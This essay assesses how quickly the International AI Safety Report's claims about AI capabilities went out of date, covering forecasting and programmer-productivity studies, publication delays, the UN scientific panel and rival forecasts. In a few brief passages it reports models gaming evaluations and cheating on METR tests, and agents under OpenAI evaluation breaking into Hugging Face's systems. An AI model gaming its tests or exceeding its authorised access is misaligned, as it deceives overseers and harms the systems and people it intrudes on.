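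Trivia questions are a problem for the explanation too. A computer can instantly mark answers to "In what year did this bridge open?", but models still get such questions wrong because one fact reveals little about the next. A model that learns a method of proof can use it on thousands of other problems, while learning when one bridge opened doesn't help with other trivia questions.

AI also acquired some abilities without any easy way to check its output. Both early editions say it can converse fluently, and the 2025 edition adds that it can generate images that are hard to distinguish from photographs. No computer program can certify that a conversation is good, but AI had an enormous supply of human examples to learn from. It does worse with languages and cultures that have little presence online. The 2026 edition cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about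 everyday life in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. A shortage of examples can explain this gap, but ease of checking can't, because the answers about Ethiopia are no harder to mark.

Bengio's original explanation for robots, scarce data, therefore covers more cases than it might seem to. AI can learn from many examples or from many attempts whose results are checked. Mathematics and programming provide both, while robots have had little of either. If that is right, models should learn to load a simulated dishwasher well before they can be trusted with a real one, because a developer can reset a virtual kitchen a million times without damaging anything.

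## Forecasting and programmer productivity, where the reports may have claimed too much

The claims about housework and false statements have held, and most of the claims that went out of date had underestimated AI. If the reports only lag behind the technology, they should rarely overestimate it. But both early editions may have done so by putting AI roughly level with expert forecasters, and the 2025 edition may also have done so by saying that AI makes programmers more productive.

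### The study behind the forecasting claim

In the interim report, Bengio writes that language models can "match the aggregate performance of expert forecasters" if they can look up information, a technique called retrieval. In the 2025 edition, he softens this to accuracy "rivalling that of expert forecasters". He cites the same single paper for both statements.

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took questions from five websites where people estimate the chances of future events, such as whether SpaceX's Starship would lift off before 1 May 2023. They tested their system on 914 yes-or-no questions published from June 2023 onwards. The training data ended before then, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

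For each question, the system searches for news, discards irrelevant articles and summarises the rest. GPT-4 then reads up to 15 summaries, writes arguments for both outcomes and gives a probability. The system makes six forecasts, three of them with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had trained on forecasts that beat the human crowd. It then averages the six, giving less weight to extreme ones. To imitate real forecasting, the researchers had it answer each question as of up to five different dates, using only articles published by then.

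They used Brier scores, where lower is better, to compare the system's forecasts with the combined forecast of each website's users. They counted only the squared error in the probability given to "yes", which gives half the score of adding the errors for both outcomes.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Share of forecasts on the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 0.250 | – |
| GPT-4 without news or extra training | 0.206 | 66.6% |
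| Full system | 0.179 | 71.5% |
| Human crowd | 0.149 | 77.0% |
| Crowd and system combined | 0.146 | 77.8% |

The system closed about 70% of the gap in score between always answering 50% and the crowd's forecasts. That was impressive for early 2024, but the system still fell short of the crowd by 0.03, about ten times the standard error of either score. Halawi and colleagues wrote only that the system "nears" the crowd.

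The system did beat the crowd on one group of forecasts, scoring 0.240 to the crowd's 0.247 (lower is better). These forecasts were made early, with at least five relevant articles, on questions where the crowd put the chance between 30% and 70%. They made up 22% of the total. Someone who always answered 50% would have scored 0.250 on them, only slightly worse than either the system or the crowd. Picking out these questions also required the crowd's forecast.

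The word "expert" is harder to judge, because anyone can join these websites and the researchers did not score experts separately. But a crowd can forecast better than experts. Halawi and colleagues cite an analysis by Metaculus, one of the five websites, in which the combined forecast of all its users beat that of its best 5, 10 or 30 users. The system may therefore have been as good as many individual experts, which would make "rivalling" defensible, but the paper didn't test this.

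The interim report also describes the questions as "statistical forecasting problems". Halawi and colleagues use that term for extending a series of numbers, such as monthly sales, and say they instead studied forecasting that relies on judgment. The interim report could fairly have said that a system with access to news came close to the combined forecast of users of five public websites. The interim report's previous sentence, that such systems forecast with reasonable accuracy "in restricted domains", was fine.

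### When AI caught up with professional forecasters

The interim report's claim was therefore false when published, judging by its own source. More evidence against it had appeared by the 2025 edition's cut-off. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), released that September, is a benchmark that uses only questions about events that have not yet happened. Expert forecasters did significantly better on it than the best language model. The 2025 edition's sentence on forecasting cites only the older paper.

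Metaculus has since run comparisons that fit the claim better, because they match teams of professional forecasters against teams of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots. Ben Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question between May and August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small that spring, but it was 20 points in spring 2025.

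Metaculus's points come from logarithms. If one team gave the actual outcome a probability of p and the other gave it q, the first team leads on a yes-or-no question by

100 × ln(p/q)

A lead of 20 points is like giving the actual outcome a 61% probability when the other team gave it 50%, while a lead of 0.26 points is like giving it 50.1%.

On this measure, the claim came true between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The interim report was up to two years early, and the 2025 edition up to about 15 months. But a statistical tie does not prove the two teams are equally good, and the cited paper described a single system, while this result combined ten bots.

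Single AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, in September 2026. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that no AI had won it before. Luck matters in any one contest, but together with the team results, this is strong evidence that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals.

An official who took the interim report literally in 2024 might have replaced a panel of forecasters with a language model and got worse forecasts. Using both would have been better. In Halawi and colleagues' tests, a weighted average of the crowd's and the system's forecasts, in which the crowd's counted four times as much, did slightly better than the crowd alone.

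### What the early productivity studies measured

More research supports the 2025 edition's statement about programmers. Bengio writes that AI assistance "makes software developers more productive" and cites gains of "anywhere from 8–22% to 56%" from GitHub Copilot, an early programming assistant.

The 56% figure comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), in which Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked programmers to build a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with Copilot needed 56% less time. The 8–22% range comes from a field experiment that counted pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for review.

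The range in the report mixes two measures, a cut in time per task and a rise in output. A programmer who needs 56% less time per task can do 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as many tasks, which is a 127% increase in output.

Each figure also has a weakness. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that writing a basic web server is unlike most programming work, and that a model's training data probably contains many similar examples. Pull requests come from real work, but a programmer can split the same change into more of them without getting more done.

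### Slower with AI in early 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR designed a trial to avoid both problems. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who contribute to large open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took two hours on average. They estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether AI would be allowed for each task. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, nobody could look more productive by splitting up the work. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

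The researchers then calculated

change in time = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1

The result was +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. The raw difference was even larger, at 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder and the researchers corrected for this. Hardly anyone had expected a slowdown. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the estimates were:

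| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Programmers' belief after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

Screen recordings give some idea of what went wrong. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write instructions, wait for the output and check it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They also knew their projects so well that an assistant could add little. Some said AI made the work less tiring, which may be why it felt faster.

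Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from this result. The trial had only sixteen participants, and AI could still help a great deal on a new project or in unfamiliar code. The trial shows that the 2025 edition's claim about programmers was false for at least one important group, even with better models than those in the Copilot studies, but it doesn't refute the claim for programmers in general.

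The trial also weakens another piece of Bengio's evidence, that programmers "perceive themselves as being more productive when surveyed", because the programmers in the trial thought they were more productive while AI was slowing them down.

### Why later measurements are less reliable

METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, by which time many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code. The trial included ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones from more varied projects. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

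| Who took part | Work | AI tools | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers in a controlled trial | One simple web server | Copilot, 2023 or earlier | 56% less time |
| Programmers in a field experiment | Ordinary work | Copilot, 2024 or earlier | 8–22% more output |
| 16 experienced open-source programmers | Their own projects | Mostly Cursor with Claude, February to June 2025 | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
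| 10 of the same programmers | Their own projects | Newer tools, from August 2025 | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| 47 other open-source programmers | More varied projects | Newer tools, from August 2025 | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |

METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people from joining. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

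Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on seven out of ten equally long tasks and 90% on the other three. The average saving is 30.5%, but if the programmer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 5%. A trial like this will miss more of AI's benefit as AI becomes more useful.

Timing the work also got harder. A programmer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting can't easily say how long either took. METR is considering other designs, including fixed tasks and trials in which each person either always or never uses AI.

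METR's other measurements err in the opposite direction. In one survey (METR, 2026), people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The first trial was under way in March 2025, and its programmers were slower with AI but believed they were faster. The two results may not conflict, since the groups differ and AI may add value without adding speed, by letting people take on work they would otherwise have skipped. But METR itself doubts that the gains were as large as reported. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

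METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses a language model to estimate, from records of seven METR employees' work with Claude Code, how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI, rather than relying on people's impressions of their own speed. This method probably overstates the savings, because the records leave out everything people did without AI and specialists would have been faster than the typical engineer. The researcher checked the model's estimates against only 34 known times.

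METR thinks AI was likely speeding up open-source programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much. The Bun and GitHub rewrites suggest that the gains on some projects are very large. No trial has shown the average gain from the agents of late 2026.

### Premature in one case, too general in the other

The forecasting claim was inaccurate about its source but later came true. The productivity claim fairly summarized the direction of the studies available in December 2024, but it generalized from simple tasks and one early tool to "software developers" as a whole. Bengio added that AI generally helps inexperienced programmers more, so a careful reader could have inferred that experts would gain less, but not that AI might make them less productive. For open-source programmers, the productivity claim was probably true by early 2026.

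These are only two statements, and both were already under suspicion, so they can't show how often the reports overstated AI's abilities. But they are evidence that not every error comes from being late. The interim report came out less than three months after Halawi and colleagues' paper, and publishing it sooner would not have corrected "match" to the paper's "nears". Someone needed to check the sentence against the paper's main table. A softer form of the error remained in an edition with 96 contributing experts.

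## How quickly each report went out of date

Closer checking would have corrected the sentence on forecasting but could not have kept the reports current. Each edition describes AI as of its evidence cutoff, is published some weeks later, and remains the newest edition for most of a year or longer.

### From cut-off to replacement

| | Interim report | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
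| Newest models considered | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3, Gemini Ultra | o1, with o3 and R1 in a late note | Models public by November 2025 |
| Evidence cut-off | Not stated | 5 December 2024 | End of November 2025 |
| Published | 17 May 2024 | 29 January 2025 | 3 February 2026 |
| Cut-off to publication | Unknown | 55 days | About 65 days |
| Summit | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | India, February 2026 |
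| Time as the newest edition | 257 days | 370 days | At least 305 days |

Each report has to be finished in time for a summit, even if a company is about to release something important. GPT-4o, for example, came out too late for the interim report's list of leading models.

For a reader, the weeks between cut-off and publication matter less than the wait for the next edition. The newest evidence in the 2025 edition was 55 days old on the day of publication and 425 days old when the next edition replaced it. Averaged over that period, its age was

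55 + 370/2 = 240 days

If the team had published on the day of the cut-off, the average would have fallen only to 185 days. Two editions a year with the same 55-day delay would have reduced it to about 148 days. Publishing more often therefore helps more than publishing faster, at least within what a team of this size could manage.

### The o3 announcement

The 2025 edition was published only 55 days after its cut-off, but a major result came out in that time. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, 15 days after the cut-off. By OpenAI's figures, the model scored 96.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for elite students, and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. It also scored up to 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and about 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored about 2%.

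Bengio responded with a "Chair's note", placed on its own page before the key findings and headed as an update on advances made after the report was written. A chart in the note compares o3 with earlier models on these tests, plotting o3 by announcement date and the others by release date. Bengio writes that o3 did better than many human experts on some, but not all, of the tests, and that many experts, "including myself", had thought until recently that the abstract reasoning result was out of reach.

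He wrote that the results were evidence that the pace of progress might stay high or even accelerate, and that they made it more urgent to understand how developers' own use of AI might speed up AI development. He also said that nobody yet had evidence of o3's effects in the real world, and that the available information was not enough to confirm or rule out major new dangers. He asked readers of the report's risk assessments to remember that AI had "gained capabilities since the report was written".

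As that request shows, the team did not update the risk assessments or the chapter on current capabilities, including its top SWE-bench score of 45% from August 2024. The score was correct for August, but an official who took it as current in February 2025 would have been relying on a figure that was far out of date. The note prevents this mistake only for readers who still remember it a few dozen pages later.

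Any statement about the best scores so far had a lifespan of −40 days, because o3 was announced 40 days before the report was published. But none of the agreed limits concerned test scores, and o3's results did not show that AI could do housework, stop making false statements or finish a multi-day project. There is also a case for using the date OpenAI released o3 to the public, in mid-April 2025, because the chapter covers systems that people could use. That gives a lifespan of about 11 weeks. The announcement date is better for an official trying to see what is coming, while the release date is better for one who wants to know what people can do with AI today.

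On balance, the note was a good remedy. It was quick to add, hard to miss, and described the right uncertainty. Rewriting the chapters in January would have required another round of review for every changed sentence, and the changes would have been based on early results from one company.

### Where the time goes

The full delay is longer than 55 days, because the evidence is already old when it reaches the writers. For example, the results of the large biology trial with novices came out 15 days after the 2026 edition, so the next edition is the first full one that can cover them. If that edition appears in early 2027, the models in the trial will be more than a year and a half old.

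The International AI Safety Report does not wait for peer review before using a source. The chart in Bengio's note, for example, draws on announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic and on data from Epoch AI. However, a preference for outside measurements does add delay, or at least lowers the reported scores. In October 2025 the first Key Update used Epoch AI's data to give the best score on SWE-bench Verified as "over 60%". That is lower than the score OpenAI had announced for o3 ten months earlier, probably because outside testers and companies run the benchmark under different conditions. The lower figure may well be fairer, but comparing it with OpenAI's would suggest that AI had got worse at programming.

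The 2025 edition also acknowledges that no index of AI capabilities was consistently kept up to date. It had to rely on separate studies, which covered different models at different dates. Epoch AI's index has since filled much of that gap, so an assessment that uses it can at least start with figures from the previous month.

Review also takes time. Bengio and colleagues describe two rounds of comments on the 2026 edition, the first from outside specialists and the second from the advisory panel and the other reviewers. The number of organisations thanked for reviewing grew from 33 in 2025 to nearly 50 in 2026, while the gap between cut-off and publication grew by only about ten days. Adding reviewers evidently doesn't have to delay publication much, though these figures don't show whether the search for consensus slows the reports in other ways.

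Companies know about their own models first, and no change in procedure can remove this last part of the delay. OpenAI was not among the 14 companies that reviewed the 2025 edition, though it did review the next one. Even a reviewer from the right company might not have been free to mention an unannounced model. Outsiders still faced this problem in October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers that came from an unreleased model nobody else could test.

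### What the Key Updates changed

The team responded by publishing short reports between editions, the first in October 2025. In its foreword, Bengio writes that AI is moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", and that significant changes can happen within months and sometimes weeks.

The update, titled *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), reported gold-medal scores at the mathematics olympiad and a rise in agents' 50% time horizon from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 2,500 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects, the best models had gone from under 5% in early 2024 to about 26%. The update also changed the explanation for progress, attributing most of the recent gains to training models to reason and letting them compute for longer, whereas earlier gains had come mainly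 from making models bigger.

The report was also cautious about AI capabilities. It cited evidence that reasoning models' scores could fall by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. On a programming benchmark designed to keep its problems out of training data, the best model without outside tools solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. The report described AI systems as complements to human researchers "rather than replacements."

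The newest evidence in the update dates from July and August 2025, so it was around two months old when the update was published, about the same as in a full edition. Other evidence was much older. For example, the estimate that AI had written 30% of the Python functions contributed by US open-source programmers is for 2024, before most of them had access to agents. A short report is less current than its length suggests because it relies on the same studies as a full edition.

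Reading the update as well as the edition still lowered the average age of the newest capability evidence between January 2025 and February 2026 from 240 days to about 165. But the update arrived when the edition was already more than eight months old, and the next edition replaced it less than four months later. An update in July would have lowered the average further, though it would have missed the olympiad results.

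The second Key Update followed on 25 November 2025 and covered safeguards and risk management instead of capabilities. It found that the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled during the year, though the frameworks' effects in practice were uncertain, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Second key update* (2025), describes it as the second of two updates.

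No third Key Update or new edition appears to have come out between February and early December 2026. During that period, AI systems settled famous mathematical problems and took over a hardened test network, so the updates seem to have stopped in the year they were most needed. By 5 December, the newest evidence in the latest edition was about 370 days old.

### The 2026 edition after ten months

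| Statement in the 2026 edition | What followed | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| AI fails at mathematics that needs "novel insight" | Unit distance conjecture, 20 May 2026 | 106 days |
| AI cannot carry out multi-day projects | Bun rewrite, Navier–Stokes, METR's November update | About 5 months to 290 days; still holds for dependable, ordinary projects |
| AI struggles to recover from basic errors in longer workflows | Every completed run on Zero Energy succeeded, 1 December 2026 | 301 days, for hacking only |
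| AI struggles to reason about physical space | General models now lead robot benchmarks but fail many chores | Weakened, no clear date |
| AI cannot do housework or avoid false statements with very high reliability | No clear counterexample | At least 305 days |
| AI does not perform equally well in languages with little presence online | No clear counterexample | At least 305 days |

The third row needs some care because the edition's word, "struggle", has no threshold. A model that works alone for 15 hours through a chain of hacking steps must be able to recover from at least some of its mistakes. Epoch AI's trial of office work suggests that this ability doesn't carry over to all long tasks.

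Other statements remain true but now understate AI's performance or use. Bengio and colleagues reported gold-medal performance at the olympiad, and within six months AI systems had earned full marks. They also reported that leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users, and by July the figure was over a billion.

The edition's statements about testing have held up best. It warns that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Four months later, METR's trouble with cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol supported this warning. After publication, Bengio also rightly emphasised the risk from agents that run for long periods with passwords and internet access. He named it as a key emerging risk at a session on 20 February 2026, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), and it led to a serious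 incident that summer.

### Are the claims failing sooner?

The shorter lifespans in the 2026 edition are not evidence of acceleration. The claim about multi-day research projects lasted 587 days in the 2025 edition and 217 in the 2026 edition, but the same result overtook it in both, so the second lifespan has to be shorter by exactly the 370 days between the editions. Any average for the 2026 edition is also skewed towards short lifespans, because the edition is only 305 days old and no claim in it can yet have a completed lifespan longer than that.

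A fairer test gives every edition the same 305 days. Nothing overtook any of the three agreed limits in the interim report within that time, or any of the three in the 2025 edition. In the 2026 edition, later results overtook two of five, novel insight and multi-day projects, if the strictest readings are set aside. That points towards faster ageing, but the numbers are tiny. If all eleven entries had been equally likely to fail early, the chance that both failures would land in the 2026 list is

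(5/11) × (4/10) ≈ 18%

The entries also overlap between editions, which makes the evidence weaker still.

The trend in time horizons is a better reason to expect shorter lifespans. Suppose a report states that agents cannot do software tasks k times as long as those they manage now. If the horizon doubles every d months, the claim should last

d × log₂(k) months

A claim with an eightfold margin stays true for 21 months at the old doubling time of seven months, and for about 11 months at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months. To stay true for the roughly 14 months between the cut-off and the next yearly edition, a claim needed a fourfold margin at the old rate and needs about a fifteenfold margin at the latest one. When experts name the nearest thing that AI can't yet do, an annual report is likely to be wrong about it before the year is out, at least for software, though there is no such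 trend to rely on for housework.

### The UN panel

Since 2026 a second international body has faced the same problem. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in their personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and launched a preliminary report 120 days later, on 1 July. Governments discussed the report in Geneva the following week.

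In that report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) commits to updates during the year and to "thematic briefs" on new developments, reasoning that any snapshot of the field needs revising. The report's benchmark figures run to about May 2026, so they were one or two months old at publication. The best scores it gives are 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, up from 26% in the Key Update, and 88% on FrontierMath.

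Parts of the report were out of date despite its recent figures. One chart, adapted from an Epoch AI analysis, kept that analysis's cut-off date. It shows agents' time horizons on a scale marked only up to four hours, but METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours that spring.

The panel lists reliability, performance across languages and cultures, physical systems, "complex or multi-step projects" and factual accuracy as remaining limitations. All but reliability in general have counterparts in the 2026 edition's list. The panel's list came six weeks after AI resolved the unit distance conjecture, and it leaves out mathematics that needs novel insight. The panel gives its limitations as examples, so the omission may mean nothing, but dropping that entry would have been right. The entry on projects was already in doubt, and on the generous reading, OpenAI's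 Navier–Stokes solution made it out of date after 69 days. The panel had prepared its readers well for this, noting that if the trend continued, agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. METR measured a time horizon of about a week in November.

The panel's first thematic brief shows that it can assess a new development within months. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published its assessment on 21 September as an "advance unedited version". In the accompanying release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Less than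 a year earlier, the first Key Update had warned that evidence of models misleading their evaluators came mainly from laboratories. That warning concerned a different and narrower behaviour, but anyone who took it as reassurance about AI agents in general needed the correction.

The panel worked quickly without overclaiming. It separated what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do, and it neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as reassuring. A brief of this kind can follow one event closely, but it does not correct a list of limitations from July.

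The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. That is ten months after the first. If the horizon for software tasks keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about sevenfold in that time, so a brief on capabilities in the meantime would be more useful to governments than a longer report at the end.

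## Whether consensus makes assessments slower than other forecasters

More frequent reports help only if the experts who write them notice change in time. Many people suspect that consensus prevents this, because experts who must agree on a text will write only what the most cautious of them accept. If so, forecasters who worked alone or competed for accuracy should have done better over the same years. The comparison is rough because the International AI Safety Report rarely makes predictions, but it shows whether anyone else expected AI to pass the reports' stated limits sooner.

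### Forecasters who competed for accuracy

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

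| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups clearly underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more than specialists did. A forecast of 2.3% is not necessarily a mistake, though, because unlikely things do happen. The four results are also related, because one unexpectedly good generation of models raises all of them.

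The same forecasters expected green technology to advance much faster than it did, so they didn't underestimate technological progress in general. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

An earlier contest had a similar result. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it the most. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still expected progress to be slower than it was. Steinhardt's own forecasts and the combined forecast of Metaculus users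 were the best calibrated, so a crowd did about as well as a well-informed individual.

The tournament also suggests that combining opinions doesn't itself make forecasts worse. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. But nobody has to agree with a median, and agreement was much harder to reach. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views on threats to humanity. If those participants had needed to write a joint sentence about the danger from AI, they would probably have had to make it vague.

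### What AI researchers expected in 2023

The experts behind the interim report mostly came from the research community, so a survey of that community is a useful comparison. In autumn 2023, about half a year before the interim report, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Respondents estimated when various tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do the task within a year if it chose to. About 250 people answered for each task. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50%.

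That year was 27 years away, or about 2050, for solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and 22 years away for proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. AI did both within about three years. The researchers also expected AI to fold laundry at least a decade before it could prove such theorems, but housework has turned out to be harder.

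Researchers who answered individually, without having to agree, expected the hardest mathematics to remain beyond AI's abilities for decades. The interim report's claim that AI could not develop "entirely novel complex ideas" therefore did not lag behind the field's expectations.

The survey also shows how unstable expert opinion can be. The researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. In a similar survey a year earlier, that date was 2060. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was 2116, though the two questions mean nearly the same thing. The form of the question also mattered. Researchers asked to name the year in which the chance would reach 50% gave a combined answer 17 years away, while the answers of those asked to give the chance for fixed years implied 34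 years.

Only 15% of the people invited took part, so the participants may not have been typical. But the difference between them and everyone else would have to be very large to change the result from 27 years to three.

### Better forecasts over one year

The most direct comparison with the 2025 edition is a survey that the forecasting site AI Digest ran at about the time of the edition's evidence cut-off. It asked people to predict AI progress to the end of 2025, and 421 did. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third, registered predictions on 13 December 2024, eight days after the cut-off, according to a post from Planned Obsolescence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

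| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
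| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. Some of the forecasters had an advantage over the report's writers because they answered after OpenAI announced o3, which had already reached 24% on FrontierMath. The forecasters also had to predict only one year ahead, compared with about three for the tournament's participants. They were unusually interested in AI, since AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, but those who expected this sooner did no better on the survey than those who expected it later.

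The forecasters did worse on the effects of AI outside benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

At the end of 2024, informed people could forecast the next year's benchmark scores fairly well, but the 2025 edition gave only an open range of speeds for future progress. Consensus is a plausible reason, since people who disagree about a number can still agree on a range that includes all their estimates. The report's mandate to produce no new material may be another, since a poll of the contributors might have counted as new material.

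AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a second survey, with questions about benchmarks, revenue, how much AI speeds up its users, and public opinion at the end of 2026. The forecasts can't be scored until the year is over.

### Forecasters who revise their dates often

The AI Futures Project works very differently from an international assessment. It is a small research group that publishes forecasts under its members' names and revises them every few months. Its best-known work is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for this, though their median dates were later.

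AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists two members' median dates for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work:

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
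| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their forecast dates several years later during 2025, partly because progress was slower than in their AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that the metrics they had predicted for 2025 were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. For example, the scenario predicted a top SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%.

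AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved both medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because agents had improved at programming faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028.

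The main reason was a METR report, published five days earlier, on an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's internal models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about test difficulty gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's subjective estimate was that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. The public version of the report leaves out some of the evidence on other causes.

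Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had estimated the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%, even with their most aggressive model. The pace therefore also surprised the people most inclined to expect fast progress.

The episode also shows that a small group can update quickly and still move the wrong way. If METR is right, Anthropic's progress had already sped up by November 2025, when Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts to later dates. The 2026 edition's evidence cut-off was the same month. If Bengio and colleagues had copied the group's latest dates, they would have printed 2030 and 2035, rather than the 2027 and 2032 they would have copied a year earlier.

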